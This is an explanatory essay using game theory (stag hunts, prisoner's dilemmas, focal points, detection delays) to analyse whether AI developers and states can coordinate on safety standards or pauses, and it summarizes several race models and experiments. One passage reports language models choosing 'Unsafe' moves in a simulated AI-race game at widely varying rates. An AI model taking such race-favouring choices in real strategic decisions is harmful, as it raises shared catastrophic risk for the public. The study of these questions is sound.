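# Focal points and expectation cascades in coordination among AI developers and regulators

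## Coordination games and what it means to shift an equilibrium

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for the same customers and engineers. Suppose someone proposes a safety standard requiring an outside laboratory to test every new model for dangerous abilities before its release. Testing costs money and delays the product. A company that adopts the standard alone falls behind its rivals and gains little safety, since their untested models are still on the market. If all the companies adopt it, they face the same delay and the industry is safer. Each company therefore adopts the standard if it expects the others to, and otherwise holds back. As a result, the industry can go for years without a standard that every company in it would prefer to have. Governments can get into the same position when a regulator wants a strict rule but fears that developers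 will move to a country without one.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a coordination game has two or more stable outcomes, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. A focal point or an expectation cascade might shift those expectations. A focal point is an option that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. An expectation cascade is a chain of adoptions or announcements in which each raises the others' estimate of how many will adopt. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. These endorsements at least looked like a cascade. People disagree about whether a lab should wait for its rivals at all. In *Against strawmanning unilateral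 pauses*, Irving (2026) defended pausing alone and resuming training if nobody follows.

### Two developers and a standard

The players of a game are the parties that make choices, here the developers. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. Let x be the share of the other developers that adopt the standard, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A developer gets a payoff of 10x − 6 if it adopts and 0 if it does not. The 6 stands for the burden of testing and delay, and the 10x for a benefit that grows as more of the others join. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The form comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) drew the payoff of each choice as a line that rises or falls with the number of others who choose the same way, and treated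 all the players as alike. Treating them as alike is a strong simplification for an industry in which a few firms matter far more than the rest.

With only two developers, A and B, x is either 0 or 1, and four outcomes are possible. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| **A does not adopt** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

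An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The definition is the mathematician John Nash's: in an equilibrium point, as Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, put it formally, each player's strategy maximizes its payoff while the strategies of the others stay fixed. To find the equilibria, one goes through the cells. If both adopt, a firm that drops out falls from 4 to 0, so neither moves. If neither adopts, a firm that adopts by itself falls from 0 to −6, so again neither moves. If one adopts and the other does not, both have a reason to move, since the adopter would gain 6 by quitting and the holdout would gain 4 by joining. "Both adopt" and "neither adopts" are the two stable outcomes. (There is also an unstable balance, in which each firm adopts with probability 0.6 and leaves the other exactly indifferent.)

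Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize, but his proof doesn't help them choose among several. In one of his examples, both players get 1 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. He listed this game as "unsolvable" because players who aim at different equilibria end up in neither, and the developers' game is unsolvable in the same sense.

### The safe choice and the better one

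Games of this shape are usually called stag hunts, or assurance games. Joint cooperation is best for everyone, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than by not cooperating. In Rousseau's original story, hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep to their posts, and each is tempted to run after a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses a two-hunter version in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing.

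Two criteria favor different equilibria in this game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. Here, that means all the developers adopting, since each then gets 4 rather than 0. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the others will do. Suppose firm A has no idea what B will do and treats both choices as equally likely. Adopting then has an expected payoff of −1 (half of 4 plus half of −6), while not adopting yields 0, so A does not adopt.

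A more general test, developed by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, compares what players lose by straying from each equilibrium. A firm loses 4 by straying from "both adopt" and 6 by straying from "neither adopts", so the products of the two firms' losses are 4 × 4 = 16 and 6 × 6 = 36. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, so the outcome without the standard is safer even though it is worse for both firms. In Skyrms's stag hunt, the products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. Whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should take priority is unsettled. Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant outcome, but in 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead.

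With more than two developers, each one's best choice depends on how many of the others adopt. The tipping share is the share of other players that must adopt before adopting becomes a player's best choice. Here it is 0.6, the value of x at which 10x − 6 equals 0. In an industry of eleven developers, each is indifferent when six of the other ten adopt and does better by adopting when at least seven do.

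The tipping share also determines where the industry ends up. Adoption falls to zero if it starts below 0.6 and spreads to everyone if it starts above. If 40 percent have adopted, adopters earn −2 and non-adopters earn 0, so adopters quit, which makes adoption even worse for those who remain, until none are left. If 70 percent have adopted, adopters earn 1, so the others join until everyone has adopted. Schelling pictured this as a hump that enough players must get over together.

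Skyrms found that when players copy whatever strategy has done best, a population of hare hunters stays that way, because a few stray stag hunters do worse than their neighbors and disappear. If players also make occasional random mistakes, the population eventually jumps from hare to stag and back, but when mistakes are rare it spends almost all its time on hare. He also pointed out that people in experiments do hunt stag at a risk to themselves, so these models leave something out.

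### What the developers have to believe

The eleven developers can leave the bad equilibrium without any change in payoffs if each comes to expect that at least seven of the others will adopt. Skyrms observed that standard game theory has little to offer on how such a change in expectations comes about. The change is hard because each developer's expectations depend on the others'. With just two developers, A and B, A will adopt if it expects B to adopt. But B adopts only if it expects A to, so A must also expect B to expect that A will adopt, and B must be confident about what A expects B to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) follows this regress through five levels and notes that it has no natural end.

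A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The encyclopedia's example is a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. Once one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now they all know that they all know. Developers can be in the same position as the students before anyone speaks. Suppose two firms, A and B, are each willing to adopt if the other does, and each has heard privately that the other is willing. A may still doubt that B has heard about A. If B hasn't, B will hold back, and A would be adopting alone at a cost of 6. An open statement in front of both firms removes the doubt, although neither learns anything new about the other's willingness.

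Even then, a firm needs some way to see what the others do. Schelling noted that this is easier in some cases than in others. A driver can count the cars with snow tires but can't tell which neighbors are vaccinated without asking them. A safety test that a company runs privately is more like the vaccination. Its rivals may have to guess at x, and with a tipping share of 0.6, a pessimistic guess is enough to keep them out.

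### When the good outcome is not an equilibrium

So far, a developer that stays out earns 0 whatever the others do. This assumption favors the standard, because a holdout can sell to adopters' customers while the adopters wait for their test results, and the more adopters there are, the more business it can take. Suppose instead that a non-adopter earns t·x, where t measures how much it can take. Skyrms considered a similar effect in the stag hunt, where a hare hunter does better if the other hunter goes after stag and leaves him all the hares. He judged that a small effect leaves the game much the same, so whether the game changes here depends on the size of t.

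A developer now prefers to adopt when 10x − 6 is greater than t·x, that is, when x is greater than 6/(10 − t). At t = 0 this is the old tipping share of 0.6. At t = 2 it is 0.75, and at t = 3 about 0.86. The good equilibrium still exists in these cases but gets harder to reach. At t = 4 the tipping share is 1. Once t exceeds 4, no share of adopters is large enough. Even a developer whose rivals have all adopted gets only 4 for joining them and t for staying out, so it stays out, and "all adopt" is no longer an equilibrium.

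With t = 5 the two-firm table becomes:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | −6, 5 |
| **A does not adopt** | 5, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so joint cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the required order of payoffs, from highest to lowest, as defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 5, 4, 0, and −6. In a stag hunt, joint cooperation has the highest payoff, so the two games differ here only in whether defecting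 alone pays more or less than joint cooperation.

The difference matters because focal points and cascades can move players from one existing equilibrium to another but cannot create an equilibrium that the payoffs rule out. Nash observed that no equilibrium can include a dominated choice, meaning one that gives a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose a standard is so prominent that every developer is certain all the others will adopt it. At t = 2, each compares a payoff of 4 from adopting with 2 from staying out, and adopts as expected. At t = 5, each compares 4 with 5 and stays out, so the expectation proves false. A cascade also fails at t = 5. Each new adopter narrows the advantage of staying out, from 6 when nobody has adopted to 1 when everybody else has, but even the last firm still gains by refusing.

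Even in such a game, a group of adopters can leave everyone better off than if nobody adopted. For example, if 80 percent of a large industry adopts at t = 5, adopters earn 2 and holdouts earn 4. Schelling called such a coalition viable. But each member would earn more by leaving, so the group lasts only if something binds its members.

### Changing expectations and changing payoffs

Schelling proposed a "major division" along these lines, between improvements that are "self-enforcing once arrived at" and those that need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some other means of making each player's choice conditional on everyone else's. A town's switch to one-way streets is self-enforcing. Drivers need a signal that everyone will switch on the same day, and after that hardly anyone wants to drive the wrong way. An announcement, a conference or a published forecast of who will sign can change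 expectations without changing the payoffs, whereas a fine, a subsidy or a large customer's refusal to buy untested models changes the payoffs themselves.

In practice one often has to do both. Suppose a regulator fines every non-adopter 2 in the prisoner's dilemma at t = 5. A developer whose rivals have all adopted now gets 4 from adopting and 5 − 2 = 3 from not adopting, so it adopts. The fine has created the good equilibrium, but the bad one remains because a lone adopter still loses 6, while a developer that joins the others in not adopting loses only the fine of 2. The game is again a stag hunt, with a tipping share of 0.8, and the developers still need a reason to expect one another to adopt. Only a fine above 6 makes adopting the best choice whatever the others do, so that expectations no longer matter.

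Repetition can deter cheating as a fine would. Developers release one model after another, so a firm that abandons the standard today may lose by it later. Suppose that after each release there is a 60 percent chance of another, and that each firm adopts at first and continues only as long as the other does. Two such firms each earn 4 per round over an expected 2.5 rounds, for a total of 10. A firm that cheats from the start earns 5 once and then nothing, because the other firm drops the standard too. Honest adoption is therefore an equilibrium again. Skyrms concluded from a similar case that repetition had only turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, since "never adopt" is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. By Harsanyi and Selten's test, "never adopt" is still the safer equilibrium, at 36 against 25. The argument also assumes that each firm can tell whether the other has complied.

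It is hard to tell from outside whether people are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling opened his paper with hockey players who would not wear helmets, even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit in the head with a stick. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to go without a helmet, but that he did so "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. His remark fits a stag hunt, in which each player would willingly wear a helmet if the others did. But the magazine also reported that many players thought helmets made them less efficient and put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, a player gains by going without a helmet when his opponents wear them, and the game may be a prisoner's dilemma, which the remark fits too. An AI company's statement that it would accept a standard if its rivals did is ambiguous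 in the same way. In a stag hunt, the company will keep its word once it trusts its rivals to adopt the standard. In a prisoner's dilemma, it may sincerely prefer that everyone adopt and would sign a binding agreement to do so, but without one it will do better by staying out, however much it trusts the others.

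## Whether AI development has a safe equilibrium to shift to

Which game AI developers are in depends on what a developer gains by racing ahead of rivals that hold back, and how much of the resulting danger falls on the developer itself. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the first formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. A team can improve its chances of winning by relaxing its precautions, as EA Forum's *AI race* explains, and a large enough prize makes that worthwhile. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that teams skimp more on safety when they know more about one another's progress.

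Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a company is more willing to cooperate the more it trusts the others to cooperate, the more it gains if everyone cooperates, the less it loses by cooperating alone, the less it gains by defecting alone, and the worse it fares if everyone defects. The last four conditions correspond to a company's four possible payoffs in a two-player game. Without values for those payoffs, the conditions are compatible with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

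### How bad a catastrophe has to be

On the prisoner's dilemma view of AI development, a country does better to continue whatever its rival does, because it takes the lead if the rival pauses and avoids falling behind if the rival continues. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quoted this warning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and replied that racing is no longer the better choice if an uncontrolled AI would do enough damage to the country that built it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had earlier called the race a "trust dilemma" for a similar reason.

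In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race toward artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which may be much larger than 1.

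A simple example with invented odds shows how C changes the game. Two equally strong states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner (W = 1). If both pause or both race, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time. When a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and when a pausing state wins there is none. Racing alone is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), and the other payoffs are calculated the same way.

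| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.16 | −0.03 | Stag hunt |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −1.00 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

The boundaries lie at C = 1.5 and C = 7.5. Roussel and colleagues found the same regions and named them Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They also found a fourth, Subversion, which appears when one state is well ahead. In this region, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all also helps, because neither side can then count on winning.

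The outcome in this model depends on the cost that governments believe in. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising and cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But this evidence is about the public and only indirectly indicates how two governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing the lead. They themselves judge that there is limited room for a moratorium at present.

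Tan (2025) concluded in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse catastrophe does nothing to restrain developers racing to deploy AI. In the model, two players choose when to deploy an AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy takes everything, the second gets roughly nothing, and a disaster ruins both, whoever causes it. Waiting therefore does not protect a player from its rival's mistakes.

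The same thing happens in the example above if a state that pauses alone is certain to lose. Against a racing rival, pausing is then worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. The C terms cancel, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a net loss, and finds that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

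However, the cancellation shows only that racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In the same example, a joint pause is also an equilibrium once C exceeds about 2.3, because a state that breaks the pause creates a risk that wasn't there before. The prospect of a severe shared catastrophe can therefore make a joint pause an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too.

Tan argues that the AI race has already begun and that a player must take its rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which covers the choice before the race starts. They found that a prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. If Tan is right that rivals no longer respond to restraint, there are no expectations to shift, and only a change in payoffs can help. He proposes making developers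 liable for the damage or giving the loser a share of the prize.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people are analyzing different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, treats races for capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same companies could be in both games at once, racing to build the strongest model while each would accept a testing standard if the others did. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts the usual picture even of the capability race, since going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

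### Stopping when the rival may not notice

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from these remarks and asked why coordination should be so hard.

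In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur with probability λ per unit of time. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built. If further development would raise a firm's profit at a faster rate than λ, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If λ is larger, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

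If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race always ends, even without a treaty or regulator. Suppose both have reached the point where a firm would stop even if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay frozen from then on. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this, find itself developing alone, and stop as well. It has no reason to wait, so neither firm goes further. In every equilibrium, the race ends no earlier than the point where a monopolist would stop and no later than this one.

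Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that news of a stop arrives after a random delay averaging 1/ω, so that a higher ω means faster detection. While the news is on its way, the firm that stopped loses ground to a rival that is still advancing, and the risk of disaster continues. In a worked example, they let profit grow at rate α = 0.5 with a firm's own technology and shrink at rate β = 0.25 with its rival's, with a discount rate of r = 0.1 and a hazard of λ = 1. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever about 1.18, and stopping alone without ever being noticed about 0.74. Against a rival that races until it hears the news, stopping first is worthwhile only if

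ω > rα / (λ − α + β) = 1/15,

that is, if the news takes less than 15 periods on average to arrive. With slower detection, racing forever is an equilibrium, though not the only one. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

The example allows a surprisingly long delay, and its 15 periods are not an estimate for AI. With a delay that long, the chance that the news arrives before the disaster is only about 6 percent. Stopping first can still be worthwhile because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The formula is more useful for showing what affects how fast detection must be. Firms need faster detection when development is more profitable or when they are more impatient. Slower detection is enough when the hazard is greater, because racing is then worth less.

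Faster detection also tempts each firm to stop second. Each wants the race to end but would rather keep developing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so both may continue past the ceiling in what economists call a war of attrition. If detection is fast, they go only slightly past it, since a firm gains little by outlasting its rival while both lose by continuing.

The temptation does more harm when a firm suspects that its rival will not stop under any circumstances. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

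Faster detection can then worsen the outcome before improving it. In the worked example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to wait and check, and every equilibrium leads to disaster. A firm can stop first and expect its rival to follow only if detection takes less than 0.6 periods. Focal points and cascades help most at a middling level of trust, where a good equilibrium is available but the firms may still be in the bad one.

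### Slowing down together

A month later, after Amodei had called for developers to pace the frontier, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) examined slowing down instead of stopping. In its model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends all profits is possible only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached, so a pause does not remove the danger until safety catches up.

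Fudenberg and Koh compared two patterns of behavior. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance at speed g. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and a leader that is not too far ahead of safety eventually waits for it. (If safety is far behind, the leader may prefer to race forever, as waiting would cost too much.)

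Whether racing, permanent pacing, or both are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, possibly growing, risk does. With α and β as before, only racing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only permanent pacing is when it is above (1 − g)α. Both are equilibria between these cutoffs.

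In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level with safety would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both paced, and about 0.345 if both raced. Both prefer the first outcome, but, as in a stag hunt, a firm that slows down while its rival races does not get the 0.40. A firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the firms racing.

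When risk is low, no promise to pace can hold. A firm that breaks away at full speed sets the frontier itself, so it earns at least what it would if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. If that is more than it would earn from pacing, the firm will break away. This argument rules out permanent pacing, but not more complicated arrangements in which firms reward or punish each other's past conduct. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, joint racing is the only equilibrium outcome.

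Faster safety research favors pacing because it leaves firms less to gain from running ahead of safety, and both cutoffs fall as g rises. But it also makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from safety more slowly. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above safety, the gain from running ahead and the danger of racing shrink together as g approaches 1. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 as long as the hazard grows by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1, so if the hazard grows more slowly than that, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

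The result depends on the risk growing gradually. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capabilities pass the safety line, fast enough safety research does remove the racing equilibrium, because the cutoffs go to zero while the hazard stays the same. The model therefore gives no general reason to think that safety research can't help developers coordinate. In the model, whether it helps depends on whether small violations of a safety limit are already very dangerous, which nobody knows for AI.

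Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, after a delay of L from building it. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard lies between the cutoffs and cannot rise above the upper one, pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside a company, could shorten the delay by tracking models before their release. In both papers, they assume firms mind a disaster only because it ends their profits. A firm that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

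### Warnings between rivals

These models also assume that both firms know how dangerous development is. In practice, one lab may find evidence of danger first and have to convince the other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that the sender is exaggerating the risk to slow it down, so even accurate evidence may not persuade it. Labs that disclose selectively to make a warning look more severe undermine trust in shared evidence generally. Labs may also be so afraid of falling behind that they would not act even on a compelling warning, because they have set their risk threshold for acting too high. In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival is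 close to being able to verify it for itself.

But a warning that a rival believes can also lead that rival to speed up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a lab can warn others about a dangerous capability only after it has seen verifiable evidence of it. The warning therefore reveals something about the lab's progress, and a rival that feels threatened may bring forward its next investment. Subsidizing such warnings makes them more common and makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce this response. Even without one, voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident if the lab issues them only to prevent a shared accident, because it would stay silent if warning didn't lower that risk.

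Together with *Racing to the Precipice*, this suggests that transparency can speed up a race when it reveals a rival's progress, but usually helps to end one when it reveals that the rival has stopped or slowed down.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online to play a simple race for money and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

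The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, p, times the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set p at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups, and 340 people completed the experiment.

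To see what kind of game this is, suppose that each player must choose between playing Safe in every round and playing Unsafe in every round. A player's expected earnings over nine rounds are then:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Two safe players tie for the prize, so each gets 50 points plus 9 from the rounds. When a safe player faces an unsafe one, the safe player loses the race and keeps only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points, while the unsafe player gets 100 plus 21.6 if there is no setback.

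"Both always safe" is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p), which requires p ≥ 0.515. "Both always unsafe" is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which requires p ≤ 0.921. Below 0.515, "both always unsafe" is the only equilibrium, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma for most of this range because two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones once p exceeds about 0.13. From 0.515 to 0.921, the game is a stag hunt with both equilibria. Above 0.921, "both always safe" is the only equilibrium.

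Within the stag hunt, the level of risk also determines how much trust a player needs. At p = 0.6, playing safe is the better choice only if a player thinks the rival is at least 68 percent likely to play safe too. At p = 0.9, a likelihood of about 3 percent is enough.

The participants did not behave accordingly. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

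One likely reason is that real players can change their minds between rounds. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, the winner then faces only a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10 percent when p = 0.9. Once Fernández Domingos and Han allowed strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safe was no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the rival, and two players who do this stay safe throughout. At 10 and 60 percent, only unsafe play was stable. The stag hunt between 0.515 and 0.921 therefore depends on players committing to one course for the whole race.

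The rival's behavior did predict unsafe play. A player whose rival had just played Unsafe had roughly 2.4 times the odds of doing the same, although this came from an exploratory analysis and does not establish cause. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead reduced unsafe play among pairs who had both just played Safe, but the result was borderline (p = 0.048 in one specification and 0.113 in another). For players who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. It is safer to conclude that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play than that falling behind drives them to it.

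*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano played it 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. Individual people varied far more than repeated runs of most models. When Pham and colleagues grouped all the players by their sequences of moves, people appeared in all eleven groups, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three mostly safe ones.

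A model may play mostly safe moves without understanding the danger. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play also ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same payoffs. Anyone who lets such agents make or simulate strategic decisions can't assume the agents will play the equilibrium that the payoffs imply.

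### What one would have to measure

Private risk, the part of the loss that falls on the racer alone, matters more than the total size of the danger. The laboratory game is derived from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only the unsafe player suffers the setback. If a single setback instead wiped out both players' earnings, as an AI catastrophe would, then against an unsafe rival, playing safe would earn 5.4 × (1 − p) and playing unsafe 68 × (1 − p). Unsafe play would therefore be an equilibrium at every risk short of certainty, though safe play would still become one at a risk of 0.515. For AI companies, the private part includes lawsuits, lost customers and damage that stays within the firm. A regulator can increase it through liability, although liability could not be enforced if the worst outcomes destroyed the courts.

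In the two-strategy game, a bigger prize would leave the safe equilibrium in place but make the unsafe one much harder to eliminate. With a prize of 1,000 points instead of 100, safe play would become an equilibrium at almost the same risk, 0.502, because the setback takes the prize away too. But unsafe play would remain an equilibrium up to a risk of 0.99. When the cost of catastrophe does not grow with the prize, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger advantage for the winner also makes the safe equilibrium harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from two other reasons to go fast, impatience and indifference to the risk borne by others. The distinction matters because a developer that is merely impatient would hurry even without rivals.

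Speed of detection is probably the easiest of these quantities to observe, because companies know how long they keep a model in-house before releasing it. It is also the one they can change without altering anyone's profits.

The number of firms matters in two ways. Splitting a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each firm also has more rivals to watch. Fudenberg and Koh's argument that a visible stop ends the race extends to any number of firms, but only if each can see all the others stop and knows that they will respond. Pham and colleagues had two of the OpenAI models play in groups of three to five and found no steady rise or fall in unsafe play as the group grew, though this is weak evidence about companies. Nobody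 has run the human experiment with more than two players in a race.

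## How focal points settle which equilibrium is played

If the payoffs leave AI developers with two equilibria, one with the safety standard and one without it, something other than the payoffs has to determine which one they play. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) proposed that people look for a clue that all of them will notice. His first example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. Asking himself where his wife would go doesn't help the husband, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. They need a focal point, such as the store's lost-and-found desk.

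### A meeting in New York

Schelling tested problems of this kind on an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. In one, they had to meet somebody in New York City on a given date, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Any other spot would have worked just as well if both people had gone there. In a simpler problem, two people won a prize if they named the same side of a coin, and 36 out of 42 said heads.

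Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. In a 2005 interview with the magazine Region Focus, Schelling explained that many of his respondents were students at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples from different colleges usually met at the Grand Central clock. A group without that habit might have chosen a different place.

A focal point must also be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, all eleven people who headed for the house met, while the four who headed for a crossroads chose four different ones. Although a house may be more eye-catching than a crossroads, two people who each head for a house on a map with three similar ones have only a one-in-three chance of meeting.

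Precedent and the status quo also influence which equilibrium is played. In another of Schelling's games, one player got a sheet marked with an X and the other got a blank sheet. Each could leave the sheet as it was or change it, and they won money only if exactly one X remained, with $3 going to the player who held it and $2 to the other. Most people left their sheets alone, including 14 of the 19 with blank sheets, even though that meant aiming for the smaller prize. This tendency works against a new safety standard, because the equilibrium without the standard already exists.

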